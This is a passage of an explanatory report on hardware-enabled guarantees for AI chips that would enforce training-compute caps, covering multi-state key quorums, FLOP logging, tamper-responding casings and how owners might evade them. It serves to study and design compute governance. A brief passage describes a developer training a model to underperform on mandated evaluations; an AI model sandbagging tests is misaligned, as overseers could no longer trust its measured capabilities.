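Dalrymple divides control of the chip between its owner and a governing authority. The owner should be able to trust that nobody can use the device to covertly read or alter data. The authority controls availability, meaning which computations the chip will run, regardless of what the owner tries to do. It can restrict the owner only through disclosed policies, which it might update as often as every ten minutes in an emergency.

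Petrie and colleagues allow for a wider range of arrangements. At one end, the chips' owner sets the rules. A laboratory could commit its chips for six months to refuse any training run above a cap. Its rivals could check the commitment, and the laboratory could not cancel it early. If the laboratory had promised to renew the commitment two months before it expired and then didn't, its rivals would have two months' warning. A government could take more control by requiring its own signed licence for each chip. At the other end, the chips accept new rules only when a quorum of states has signed them.

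Petrie and colleagues expect a gradual move along this range. Companies already buy confidential computing to protect their models from theft, and attestation comes with it. Governments could then require a secure, verifiable design in some data centres, beginning with those abroad that run export-controlled models. Later, perhaps after a serious incident, the major powers might want to check one another's training runs and would extend the existing system while they developed a better one. Their experts would examine the design documents, take sample chips apart and set up monitoring of the factories.

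The second step relied on the AI Diffusion Framework, an American export rule of January 2025 that the US Commerce Department announced it was rescinding that May. The third step also has a problem, because China is unlikely to trust a device that began as an American condition for buying American chips. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) mention long-standing suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards. They accept that a sufficiently suspicious state may insist on a completely new, jointly developed design.

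### Five keys and four signatures

Suppose five states each hold one key, and chips accept a change to the ruleset only if four of the states sign it. The ruleset caps training at 10²⁶ FLOP. It expires after three months, and a chip without a valid ruleset stops working, so nobody can keep using an old version.

If State E leaves the agreement, its chips still enforce the cap, because removing the cap takes four signatures and E has only one. If E refuses to install new rulesets, its chips stop working within three months. E can avoid the cap by making or buying unrestricted chips, but that takes time, and the other states can react. States A to D can still change the rules, but only unanimously, so each of them now has a veto. They might prefer to delete E's key and require three signatures out of four. The interim report *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne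 and colleagues, 2024) describes a design in which each update can change both the list of signers and the number of signatures needed. Dalrymple calls this "a quorum to change the quorum".

But the four could do the same to E if it had never left. They could also write a rule that slows down the type of chip E mainly uses. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect major states to demand a veto, and in their basic design every signer must approve every change. This means the rules can't become stricter than the most risk-tolerant signer will accept.

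Now suppose all five states are still members and algorithms have improved. A, B and C want to halve the cap, but D and E refuse. Three signatures are too few, so the cap stays where it is and allows more capable models every month. It takes two states to block a change here. (Aarne and Petrie give the number of votes needed to block as n − k when k of n must sign, but that would be one, and the other four could still pass the change. The correct number is n − k + 1.)

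The problem gets worse when the three months run out, because the five states need four signatures even to renew the old ruleset. D and E can withhold theirs until the others give them what they want, and if nobody yields, the chips in all five states stop. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a smaller number of signers extend the current ruleset. If one signature were enough, E could publicly agree to a lower cap, then secretly extend the old ruleset and use it in a hidden data centre, where the chips could not detect that a newer one existed. If three were required, E would need two accomplices to do this. D and E could no longer stop all the chips by withholding their signatures, but any three states still could.

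The same votes decide when the pause ends, so two states can keep the cap in place even if the other three are convinced that somebody has built verified AI. Whether this helps or does harm depends on which side is right about the AI.

The signatures give much less protection if A makes most of the chips, because A could openly stop fitting the device. If it then made 50,000 unrestricted chips a month, each as fast as an H100, and put each to work on arrival, it would finish the 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP run from the first section in about nine weeks. The other four have enough signatures to lift the cap on their own chips, but only if they all agree. If D refuses, B, C and E stay under the cap while A trains.

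A could also cheat secretly, by weakening the guarantee processors it makes or diverting AI chips before anyone seals them in. The security of the assembly chain is outside the memo's scope. Aarne and Petrie propose oversight of chip factories and a register of AI chips. Alternatively, two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for every device, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Aarne and Petrie also suggest spreading production so that no state or bloc can make the chips alone. In 2025 no single state had a complete domestic supply chain for frontier chips, which makes this more plausible.

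### The danger of abuse

Whoever holds enough keys can decide what AI chips around the world compute. Aarne and Petrie concede that such a regime "would have significant potential for abuse in many ways". A government with the power to license individual chips could refuse licences to a company for serving the opposition. A group of governments could forbid a kind of AI model because they disliked what people used it to say.

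As one protection, Petrie and colleagues want the design and the rules to be public. Owners could compile the firmware themselves from the published code, and auditors could compare the design with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. This would make it hard for a government to hide a back door, but it wouldn't stop a quorum from abusing its power openly.

The circuit that responds to tampering by erasing the keys or destroying the chip is separate from the guarantee processor, so neither a hostile government nor a hacker should be able to trigger it remotely. An attacker who could do so might wreck a country's AI chips in an afternoon. However, Petrie and colleagues call a licence for general use "effectively a remote off-switch". If the licence lapsed, the owner's chip would be undamaged but would stop working.

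To address this, the designers propose a baseline ruleset, which a chip falls back on when its licence or its rules expire. It would permit any computation on a small enough cluster. It could also permit particular workloads that the authorities had signed as safe, such as running a certain model with its safeguards in place, and nobody could withdraw that permission later. During a pause, hospitals and businesses could keep using existing models even if the signers stopped cooperating. The baseline would also weaken D and E's threat in the example, since a lapsed ruleset would no longer stop all computation.

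This may be the most useful of the protections for a pause, but it is also the hardest to build. Aarne and Petrie think a baseline ruleset would be very challenging to include in early versions. The authorities could not reliably force owners to install a corrected baseline, so a loophole in the original might last as long as the chips. A model that looks safe when the authorities approve it may prove dangerous once people find new uses for it.

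The interim report adds that a determined government could achieve much the same control without special chips, by restricting sales of powerful chips to licensed cloud companies and ordering those companies to monitor their customers. That is true within its own borders, but it cannot currently stop a chip in another country's data centre, whereas a quorum could. Requiring several states to consent protects them from one another, but it protects citizens less when their governments all want to restrict the same thing. Dalrymple's remedy was an update that would permanently limit what later updates could do, so that the signers could give up a power.

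### What the 2025 reports changed

In Dalrymple's original vision, the chips would enforce an agreed ruleset by themselves. They would have no software bugs and would withstand any physical attack. They would never need to report to an authority, and no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. According to the memo, this design would remove the need for chip registries, location tracking and inspections.

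By April 2025 Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, had concluded that key parts of this were probably infeasible, at least in early versions. A chip cannot detect what people do with its results. For example, when an AI searches a program for security holes, the computation looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. Nobody can yet define the safety of a frontier model precisely enough for a chip to test it automatically while the developer tries to cheat.

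If the chip can't decide such questions, somebody else needs information from it, which means losing some privacy. Inspections would reduce privacy further, because nobody could justifiably trust a new tamper-proof casing without occasionally inspecting it, and inspectors need a register of who has the chips and where. Aarne and Petrie's plan for an international system includes both inspections and a register.

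Permanent limits on future rules would require someone to define terms such as "back door" and "kill switch" in a formal language, and to write a bottom layer of firmware that was correct from the start, because nobody could ever update it. Even then, nothing would oblige the governments that set the rules to limit their own powers. Petrie and colleagues judge permanent limits most likely infeasible in early versions, which for now removes Dalrymple's best answer to the danger of abuse.

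They therefore widened the definition of a flexHEG to include devices that only verify. The owner of such a device can prove compliance to others or refuse to, and any punishment has to come from outside the chip. Petrie and colleagues think that a device that only verifies, with no forced updates, is probably the best way to preserve the spirit of the original. But two months earlier Dalrymple had described control over availability as part of what makes something a flexHEG, and these devices don't provide it.

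Aarne and Petrie also argue that verification may hold an agreement together better than enforced rules, and they use a simple model of two rival powers to show why. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side, winning a race to dominate AI is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability p. If it doesn't, the side that defected first wins with probability q. The expected value of defecting is W × (1 − p) × q, and a side does better by defecting if this is more than 1.

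With W = 1.5 and p = 0.1, the values they consider reasonable, defection is worthwhile only if q is above about 0.74. Under verification, the victim sees the defection quickly and can respond with unrestricted chips, so q might be close to 0.5 and defection would be worth about 0.68. Under enforced rules, a state might secretly discover a flaw that frees its own chips while its rival's remain locked. If this raised q to 0.85, defection would be worth about 1.15, and the agreement would break. The state could also find allies to help block any update that might free the rival's chips.

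The result depends heavily on how much a state wants to win. At W = 2 the threshold for q falls to about 0.56, so even a small head start would tempt a state to defect. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that most states would prefer defeat by other humans to destruction by AI, which makes defection more attractive than the model suggests. They also warn that if a verification agreement collapses, both sides can immediately put all their chips into a race that enforced rules would slow down.

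These difficulties affect a compute cap less than they would most rules. Enforcing a cap doesn't require judging anyone's intentions, and Aarne and Petrie consider caps on inputs such as total FLOP relatively feasible. But if the chips don't force updates, every owner has to accept each reduction in the cap voluntarily, under threat of retaliation.

Aarne and Petrie sketch one way a pause could use strict rules from the beginning. In their scenario, a major incident convinces governments that the danger is real but leaves them unsure of its extent, and they pause frontier research. New chips then arrive with a ban on every workload above a moderate FLOP threshold, and the signers add exceptions as they learn what is safe. These chips go first to data centres that run approved models, and research gradually moves onto them. The pause would start while nearly all the world's chips were still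 unrestricted, so governments would have to enforce it by other means for the first years.

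## How a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee would enforce a training limit

A training compute cap applies to a model, but thousands of chips share the work of training it. Each chip's matrix multiplications look much the same whether or not the whole job is permitted. To enforce the cap, the guarantee processors on all those chips have to combine their compute counts into one total for the model. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how the processors could do this.

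### What is inside the enclosure

A flexHEG's secure enclosure holds the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the chip passes through the guarantee processor, or through a buffer that the processor can read. Petrie and Aarne call a component in this position an interlock. An interlock can record, encrypt or hold back data. Several AI chips could also share one enclosure and one guarantee processor. The scheme works only if the enclosure keeps the owner's tools out, which is a separate problem.

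AI chips are complicated and their designs are trade secrets, so people outside the manufacturer may not trust what a chip reports about itself. The interlock's position lets the guarantee processor rely instead on its own clock and its own reading of the traffic. The processor can also read the chip's memory, incoming instructions, built-in performance counters and power use. Power readings give only a rough picture, but they are hard to fake without physical changes. To disguise a job, an owner would have to make all these sources agree.

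The guarantee processor can also repeat a random sample of the AI chip's calculations and compare the answers. Petrie and Aarne want the processor to be fast enough to check one of the 192 computing blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell chip, which would require about half a per cent of that chip's speed.

### How the devices recognise one another

A guarantee processor must verify that each count it receives comes from a genuine device. Before a job starts, the operator declares which devices will send data to which, identifying each by a unique ID. Each guarantee processor uses this plan to find its recipients and looks up their public keys. It then generates a random session key and sends each recipient a copy encrypted with that recipient's public key, so that only the genuine recipient, which holds the matching private key, can decrypt it.

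From then on, the devices encrypt everything they exchange, and each message carries a code that reveals any alteration. A chip without a guarantee processor can't join because it has no approved key.

Each sender uses the same session key for all its recipients, since AI chips often send the same data to many others. But anyone who breaks into one recipient can forge messages from every device that sent it a key. To limit this risk, Petrie and Aarne suggest that senders occasionally sign a fingerprint of what they have sent, using a private key that no recipient has.

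The devices could look up public keys in a local table or request them from an outside authority. With a local table, an operator can set up a cluster without telling anyone. If the devices have to ask an authority, the operator must report each cluster before the cluster starts work, and the authority can refuse. Rival states may not trust a table from the manufacturer, so Petrie and Aarne propose that every party monitoring the factories publish its own table. Anyone could then compare the tables.

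### Counting to 10²⁶

Suppose the parties to a pause set the cap at 10²⁶ FLOP, and each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, like an H100 at 40 per cent of full speed. One chip performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day, so the cap allows about 2.9 million chip-days. A laboratory could use about 29,000 chips for 100 days, or 290,000 chips for 10 days.

A rival can't rely on the laboratory's own records, because the laboratory could falsely report training as ordinary use, or one long training run as several short ones.

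In the method Petrie and Aarne propose, each guarantee processor keeps a log with one line for every device whose work could have affected the data it now holds. At the start, the operator turns the AI chip off and on again to clear its memory, and the guarantee processor opens a new line for itself at zero. Whenever it sends data to another device, it puts its whole log in front of the data. The receiving device copies any lines it lacks, and if both logs have a line for the same device, the receiving device keeps the higher number.

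For example, chip A performs 5 units of work and sends the result to chip B, which has performed 3. B's log now contains 5 for A and 3 for B, a total of 8. When B sends its result back, A copies the line for B and also gets the correct total of 8. If the chips passed on only their totals, A would add B's 8 to its own 5 and get 13.

Such errors would grow quickly in training, where chips constantly exchange results. Suppose two chips each do one unit of work, then swap totals and add them. After 30 rounds of this, each chip's total would be about 36 million times the work the two had actually done.

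By the end of the 100-day run, the log has about 29,000 lines, each showing about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and takes up less than a megabyte. Petrie and Aarne estimate about 30 megabytes for a million devices, which is small compared with the gigabytes that AI chips typically send one another. The load would be heavier for short, frequent messages, and they suggest that some devices could summarise the counts of a whole group.

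The guarantee processors block any operation that would take the total past 10²⁶ FLOP. For example, they would stop a laboratory from merging an intermediate result that took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP with an unrelated one that took 5 × 10²⁵.

The total is only as accurate as the count on each chip. Petrie and Aarne assume that the device can keep this count, perhaps from performance counters, instructions or power use. If the count missed a fifth of the work on every chip, the run could reach 1.25 × 10²⁶ FLOP before it stopped. The log may also miss work whose results no device passes on, such as failed attempts to generate reasoning examples for training. Reinforcement learning can involve many failed attempts, so this omission could be large.

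### Why a model's history has to travel with it

Large training runs break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Developers regularly save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, and restart from the latest one. If the count were stored only on the chips, it would disappear whenever the operator cleared them for a restart.

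The guarantee processors would therefore attach a signed log to each checkpoint, and the devices that load the checkpoint would start from that log. Work done between the last checkpoint and a crash would not count toward the total, which is fair because it had no effect on the saved model. The log would get longer with every restart. If all 16,000 devices had started a new line after each of Meta's 466 interruptions, it would have reached about 7.5 million lines, so the devices would probably have to merge old lines.

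The same log covers further training of an existing model. Suppose a laboratory spends 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a model and sells it to a company in another country. The company's devices read the log and allow another 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 20 days on 29,000 chips. The log is necessary because nobody can reliably tell from a model's parameters how much computation produced them.

An owner might try to get rid of the log by copying the model to an ordinary computer and bringing it back disguised as training data. A limit on file size would not prevent this. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2 terabytes, while 20 trillion tokens of text might take up 80 terabytes, so the owner could easily hide the model in the training data.

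As a defence, Petrie and Aarne suggest that the device record a fingerprint of all data from outside. The owner would then need a signed statement from an auditor who had inspected data with the same fingerprint and found that people had made it. The auditor might check only random samples. Confirming that people made the data is likely to get harder as more of the text online comes from AI.

The other defence is to make outside data wait. The device would accept it only if an auditor had seen its fingerprint, say, three months earlier, or if the fingerprint had been on a public blockchain that long. An owner could still smuggle a model back in, but would have to wait three months each time. Petrie and Aarne calculate that it would take at least 30 months to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in steps of 10²⁶. Most of that time would be waiting, so extra chips would not help much. The delay limits how quickly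 an owner could exceed the cap, which is useful for a short pause but much less so for one that lasts ten years.

Two clusters might instead try to train one model together while passing their results off as outside data. They would have to exchange results constantly, so delaying incoming data by a few seconds could slow them considerably. The devices could let in small amounts of data without explanation or delay, as long as they kept a running total.

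A laboratory could also train several models up to the cap, move them to ordinary chips, and train them further there or merge them. Petrie and colleagues think this would probably improve the models no more than a tenfold increase in training compute would, and they suggest setting a cautious limit on which models may leave the flexHEG system. A cap meant to prevent anything better than a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP might therefore allow only models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP to leave. The devices could encrypt models above that limit so that they would run only on other flexHEGs.

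### Turning thousands of records into one claim

The laboratory would use signed records, which Petrie and colleagues call receipts, to show a rival that it stayed under the cap without revealing how many chips it used or how it designed the model.

A guarantee processor adds up receipts showing how much work each device contributed to a result, then signs a new receipt with only the total. It can then sign a final receipt certifying that the model with a certain fingerprint was trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The laboratory gives the rival only this final receipt, so the rival can check the signature without learning anything else about the run. A guarantee processor must produce the summary because the laboratory could falsify its own.

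But this shows only that one model is under the cap, and the rival may worry more about a model the laboratory hasn't mentioned. To prove that no such model exists, the laboratory has to account for how all of its chips' time was used, which Petrie and colleagues call compute accounting.

Suppose the laboratory has 50,000 devices, which provide 5 million chip-days over 100 days. Its receipts show that training a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP took 2.6 million chip-days and serving customers took 1.7 million. The devices were idle for the other 0.7 million, which the guarantee processors can also certify. These uses total 5 million, which left no chip-days on these devices for a secret run. If the receipts covered only 3.2 million chip-days, the missing 1.8 million would be enough for about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of unexplained work.

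The rival still has to know that the laboratory has no undeclared chips.

### Rules that need more than a count

A device can enforce a compute cap with almost no understanding of what its chips are doing, but it does have to recognise ordinary use of a finished model, which the rule needs to exempt. Answering a question also uses FLOP, so if the device simply stopped at the cap, nobody could use a model that had reached it. Authorities could sign particular workloads as safe, as Petrie and colleagues suggest for the baseline ruleset, so that the device would only have to compare fingerprints.

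A maximum cluster size is even simpler. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues describes chips that exchange data with other chips very slowly by default. An owner can request that a group of chips form a cluster, and they connect at full speed after verifying which chips are in it and that their combined computing speed is below the limit. Traffic in and out of the cluster has to stay slow only on average over several days, so the owner can still load data quickly at the start and remove results quickly at the end. With a limit of 1,000 chips, one cluster would take about eight years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

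This rule could exempt small users from all the other rules. Like the fixed sets in the Compute Pause Button, it is vulnerable to training spread across separate clusters.

To enforce an expiring licence, the device only needs to measure time or use. The people who issue the licence make the difficult judgements, such as whether a laboratory has passed an audit. Petrie and colleagues argue that an expiring licence is the only reliable way to switch a chip off remotely. An owner can block a shutdown signal, but gains nothing by blocking a renewal. The device needs a secure clock, because if it counted only operating time, an owner could save licences for later by leaving chips unused.

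To enforce required evaluations, the guarantee processor has to do more than count operations. At 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, for instance, it might halt training until the model had taken a set of automated tests. Depending on the score, training could continue, or the developer might first have to add safeguards. The device has to make sure that the tests run on the real model and that the developer doesn't change the result. It could also keep the questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the examiner. Researchers have already done this in a prototype using existing confidential computing.

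However, no device can yet tell whether the test measured what the model can really do. A developer could train the model to do badly on purpose. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem, and say it would also be very difficult to check for such training without exposing the developer's secrets.

To enforce some rules, the device would have to identify what kind of training is running. Governments might want to forbid reinforcement learning, for example, or an especially risky model design. The device would then need a record of the operations and their order, which is far larger than a count of operations. Petrie and Aarne estimate that this record would take about 10 kilobytes a second for each chip. For 29,000 chips over 100 days, that comes to about 2.5 million gigabytes, compared with less than one megabyte for the FLOP log.

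Developers could declare each operation as it happened, while the guarantee processors checked a sample. Petrie and Aarne consider this the most valuable method to develop, but say it needs a lot of research. A quicker method is to look for patterns in power use, memory and traffic that are typical of forbidden work. This method would sometimes flag permitted jobs, and a state that didn't mind being caught could keep adjusting a forbidden job until it passed.

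A developer could get around the cap even if the devices counted training compute perfectly. It could train ten models separately, each with just under 10²⁶ FLOP and each for a different kind of question, and then build a system that sends every question to the right model. The devices could not easily detect that the ten models were meant to work together. Petrie and colleagues expect such a system to be less intelligent than a single model trained with the same total compute, so a lower cap could partly compensate. They also propose that developers report what each model is for, since a series of similar runs at the same time would look suspicious.

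### The update every three months

The rules will need changes as people find loopholes and security flaws. In Petrie and colleagues' example, every three months each guarantee processor has to install an update signed by whoever controls the ruleset. If the owner misses the deadline, the guarantee processor blocks the AI chip. A training run can resume from its last checkpoint once the owner installs the update. In a gentler version, the chip falls back on the baseline ruleset instead.

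Petrie and Aarne propose enforcing this through the licence. Each licence would specify the oldest version of the rules that the device may use, and the AI chip would stop if the licence expired or the device's version was older than that.

If the signers halved the cap to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP the day after a laboratory renewed its licences, the laboratory could ignore the change for about 90 days. In that time, 29,000 chips can perform 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so the laboratory could train a model with nearly twice the compute allowed by the new cap without breaking any rule that its chips enforce.

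A weekly licence would reduce this to about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but data centres would have to renew their licences every week. Petrie and Aarne suggest automating renewals with a data diode, a connection that physically allows data to flow in only one direction. Licences could then come in without the risk of the laboratory's secrets leaking out by the same route.

A faulty forced update could also disable the guarantee processors, which could shut down every chip that installed it. The interim report by Petrie and colleagues says that recovering from a bad update without weakening security needs more work. It also mentions a milder alternative, in which up-to-date devices would not work with outdated ones. An owner who needed to connect to other people's chips would then have a reason to update, but a state with a large enough cluster of its own might not.

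Devices that only verify don't need forced updates, because their signed claims include the version of the rules they used. A rival can reject claims based on an old version.

### From new software to new chips

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways to add these functions to AI chips. Those that need fewer hardware changes are quicker to introduce but generally easier for an owner to defeat.

| Approach | What changes | What it makes harder | What remains exposed |
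|---|---|---|---|
| Software | A checking program runs on the ordinary processors that manage the AI chips | Faking the record of a job | The owner can run other software instead, or attack the hardware |
| Firmware | Processors already on the AI chip or its board run new code signed by their manufacturer | Replacing the checking code, or running without a licence | Physical attacks during start-up |
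| Retrofitted hardware | A new network card or plug-in module acts as the guarantee processor | Hiding what chips exchange over the network | The owner may disconnect the device or divert chips before anyone fits it |
| Integrated hardware | The AI chip or its circuit board includes a guarantee processor | Altering signals, or diverting chips before anyone fits the device | Outsiders may find the design hard to inspect |

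Software can show how an owner used a chip but can't stop the owner from using it differently. Petrie and Aarne think software may be enough for regulation within a country, where a company would struggle to hide a major effort to cheat. Between states, they see it as a stopgap, ideally used alongside inspections and intelligence work.

Firmware can enforce a licence. Nvidia's chips reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors that could run the licence checks, and at least one has access to everything on the chip. But the chip accepts only code that the manufacturer has signed, so nobody else can add these checks without the manufacturer's help. An attacker with physical access may be able to make the chip accept unauthorised code by disturbing the voltage just as the chip checks the signature. Designers have defences against this, such as checking the signature more than once.

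For a group with little help from chipmakers, Petrie and Aarne favour replacing the network card, which connects AI chips to the rest of the data centre. The card already handles the chips' traffic and often has encryption circuits, and Amazon uses its own cards as a similar security barrier. But large data centre companies have built their own networks around existing cards, so replacing them would be expensive.

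A network card also can't monitor traffic that bypasses it, such as the data that the 72 AI chips in Nvidia's NVL72 rack exchange over separate, faster links. Devices could probably still enforce a compute cap by logging the whole rack as one entry, but the enclosure would then have to protect the rack, not just each chip.

The main cost in performance comes from encryption. Petrie and Aarne assume about 75 operations for each byte and compare the total with the speed of an H100:

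| Traffic that the device encrypts | Data per second | Share of the chip's computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Route to the wider network | 128 gigabytes | About 0.5 per cent |
| Fast links between AI chips | 900 gigabytes | About 3 per cent |
| Connection between the chip and its memory | 3,000 gigabytes | About 11 per cent |

These are rough estimates, and special circuits could reduce the loss. If the chips had to do the work, a loss of 3 per cent would lengthen the 100-day run by about three days, and a loss of 11 per cent by about twelve. Keeping the memory inside the enclosure reduces the loss because the device doesn't need to encrypt the connection. Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would normally accept a cost increase of 1 or 2 per cent, 5 per cent if regulations required it, and 20 per cent with strong political support.

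Petrie and Aarne also describe a scheme that needs less computation, in which every message appears to carry a signature but only a random few signatures are real. The devices check some of the real ones, and an attacker can't tell which messages are safe to alter. However, the data stays unencrypted, and an attacker who changes only a few messages may escape notice. They suggest always authenticating the most important messages, such as those that carry the FLOP count.

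## Whether the device can be protected from its owner

Owners of most protected hardware want the protection to work. A bank that keeps its encryption keys in a sealed module fears thieves and dishonest staff, and will investigate if somebody opens the module. A flexHEG's secure enclosure has to keep out the owner, which has years to try, can practise on as many chips as it is willing to ruin, and might gain a decisive lead in AI if it succeeds.

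Petrie and Aarne expect the attacker's resources to grow with the stakes. A company that evades domestic rules has to rely on a few trusted employees, because anyone else might report it. Volkswagen's emissions fraud, however, involved dozens of employees. A state that secretly breaks a treaty might assign hundreds of specialists, and one that has openly left might assign thousands. Dalrymple wants the limits to hold even if foreign governments covertly help the owner.

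In theory, cryptography alone could remove the need to protect the device from its owner. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a computation obeyed a rule without revealing the computation, and nobody has to trust the machine that produced the proof. But *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the American think tank IFP, calls such methods "egregiously expensive" for AI, so for now the guarantee depends on a physical casing.

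### What the casing has to notice, and what happens next

Tamper-evident hardware shows a trace if anyone opens it, tamper-resistant hardware is slow to break into, and tamper-responding hardware reacts to a break-in, as a cash box does when it sprays its banknotes with dye. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident casing is enough for a flexHEG that only verifies. A flexHEG that enforces limits also has to respond to tampering, or the owner could disconnect the guarantee processor and keep using the AI chip.

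The usual sensor is a conductive mesh, a fine pattern of wires that covers the inside of the casing. A circuit constantly measures the mesh's resistance or capacitance, which changes if a tool cuts or moves a wire. *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry* (Götte and Scheuermann, 2026) describes a low-cost way to monitor a mesh more closely by sending pulses along the wires and examining the echoes.

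Radio sensing monitors the space inside the casing. A transmitter fills the space with radio waves, and a receiver records the pattern they make as they bounce around. Anything that enters changes that pattern. Petrie and Aarne cite a prototype, but researchers had tested it only with metal probes. Other sensors can detect radiation, laser light, voltage disturbances and rapid temperature changes. If each sensor can trigger the response by itself, an attacker can't defeat the system by disabling one central alarm.

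The sensors need their own power, or the owner could disable them by unplugging the device. A battery would keep them running, and shippers could supply power in transit, as they do for refrigerated goods. The 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, also suggests a fail-safe circuit that holds back a self-destruct charge only while powered, so cutting the power would destroy the chip.

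A physically unclonable function needs no battery. The device measures tiny random variations in the casing and calculates its secret key from them. Damage to the casing changes the measurements, so the device can no longer produce the key. However, this calculation may take seconds, and some attacks require a response within milliseconds.

The standard response to a tamper alarm is to erase the chip's keys. Without them, the owner can't sign false claims or decrypt protected models. But the chip can still do arithmetic, which may be all an owner needs to break a pause. Designers could encrypt the chip's firmware so that it won't run without the key. Petrie and Aarne object that one leaked copy of the firmware would make every disabled chip usable again, and a single disloyal employee of the manufacturer could leak it.

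To stop further training, the response therefore has to ruin the chip. Petrie and colleagues include this as an optional feature, which could work by blowing many microscopic fuses. Petrie and Aarne suggest antifuses, which are connections that close permanently under high voltage. Thousands or millions of them could make a chip useless, but its designers have to include them from the start. Manufacturers could more easily add capacitors to existing boards to send a destructive surge through the chip. Nanothermite, a material that burns very hot, is more experimental. Speakers at the security conference BSides Las Vegas (2025) described their own chip-destroying response as "immediately deployable" and suggested fitting it where chips are made.

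The memo graded its components between level 2 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, where a technology is little more than an idea, and level 6, where a prototype has worked in realistic conditions. It aimed to raise them all to at least level 7. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates tamper-proof chips as moderately feasible and one to five years away. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that tamper-proof server enclosures still need to be designed. In April 2026, Ansari wrote in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that nobody had yet fabricated the flexHEG design or tested it against physical attack.

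AI companies have their own reason to pay for some of this work, because they fear theft. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) requires buyers to put tamper protection into their contracts for AI chips, and to raise it with chipmakers before the design is final. In a job advertisement that jonathan h posted on LessWrong, TamperSec, which makes enclosures for AI hardware, claims that its product prevents even nanometre-scale changes to a chip. But a company that fears thieves mainly needs a device that erases its secrets, and has little reason to buy one that destroys an expensive chip to stop the company itself from using it.

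### What a sealed chip costs its owner

An Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, about as much as a small electric heater, and that heat must leave through the casing. If the casing wall sits between the chip and its cooling plate, the wall must be very thin and conduct heat well. If the cooling plate is inside the casing, air or liquid must pass through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest blowing air through a metal-coated foam that leaves no straight path to the chip, and using radio sensing to check the foam's shape. A liquid-cooled device could keep its own coolant in a closed loop and pass only heat to the outside.

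Repairs are harder, because a technician who opens the casing looks just like an attacker. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to open a sealed casing. But AI chips fail often. Meta's Llama 3 training run was interrupted 466 times, and the company traced 78 per cent of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed hardware problems. At that rate, a sealed rack of 72 chips would have a hardware fault about every five weeks, though a restart would clear some of these faults. The manufacturer could include spare chips. This is fairly easy in Nvidia's 72-chip rack, where the chips connect through central switches, but harder in the grid that Google uses, where data has to be routed around each dead chip.

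False alarms could also be expensive. If one casing in a thousand gave a false alarm each year, an owner with 200,000 individually sealed chips would lose 200 a year. These losses would also make inspectors' work harder, since an owner could practise breaking casings and report the ruined chips as false alarms.

Somebody could also turn the self-destruct mechanism against the owner. Keeping it separate from the guarantee processor is meant to prevent remote triggering, but this works only if the manufacturer built the device honestly. Petrie and Aarne warn that a state might add a hidden trigger that disables a rival's chips on a signal or a set date, or a flaw that causes occasional errors. They compare such a flaw to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. With the memo's fail-safe, an enemy might not need a hidden trigger, because a long enough power cut could destroy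 the chips.

A quorum can protect owners from the misuse of licences, but not from a tamper response, which has to act before anybody can vote on it. Ansari expects chip-importing states to resist any remote power to disable their chips, because a few chip-producing countries, mainly the United States, would hold that power.

### How well existing protected hardware holds up

The best evidence that such casings can work comes from hardware security modules, the sealed devices in which banks and others keep encryption keys. The American standard FIPS 140 grades them, and its highest level, 4, requires a module to detect attempts to penetrate it from any direction and erase its secrets. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne counted four devices at this level, from IBM and Private Machines, and knew of no public break of any of them. Researchers once extracted a key from an older IBM module, but they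 did so by exploiting its software and left the casing intact.

That is a good record, but it is unclear whether it would hold against a state. The manufacturers publish little about their defences, since secrecy makes an attacker's work harder. A flexHEG can't rely on secrecy in the same way, because rival states will trust it only if they can examine the design, which also shows them what they would have to defeat.

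An AI accelerator is also harder to protect than a security module. A security module is small, runs fairly cool and exchanges little data, so a mesh can surround it almost completely. An accelerator needs large openings for heat and fast data connections. A security module can respond to an attack by instantly erasing its secrets, which are mostly what make it valuable. Erasing an accelerator's keys leaves its computing power intact, and that is much of its value.

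Confidential computing already runs on AI chips, but Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia doesn't claim its version is secure against sophisticated physical tampering. Ansari writes that such systems generally aren't designed to resist these attacks. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have defeated the protections in current confidential-computing products. Signed claims from today's chips are therefore weak evidence of how a state uses those chips.

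Nuclear inspectors seal containers and put cameras in storerooms so that they can tell on their next visit whether anybody has opened something. The seals only have to reveal tampering, not prevent it, but Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals without leaving a trace. They still think the method would adapt fairly easily to data centres, which usually have cameras already. But a sealed container can sit untouched for years, while an AI chip needs power, cooling and occasional repairs.

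### Opening one casing and opening thousands

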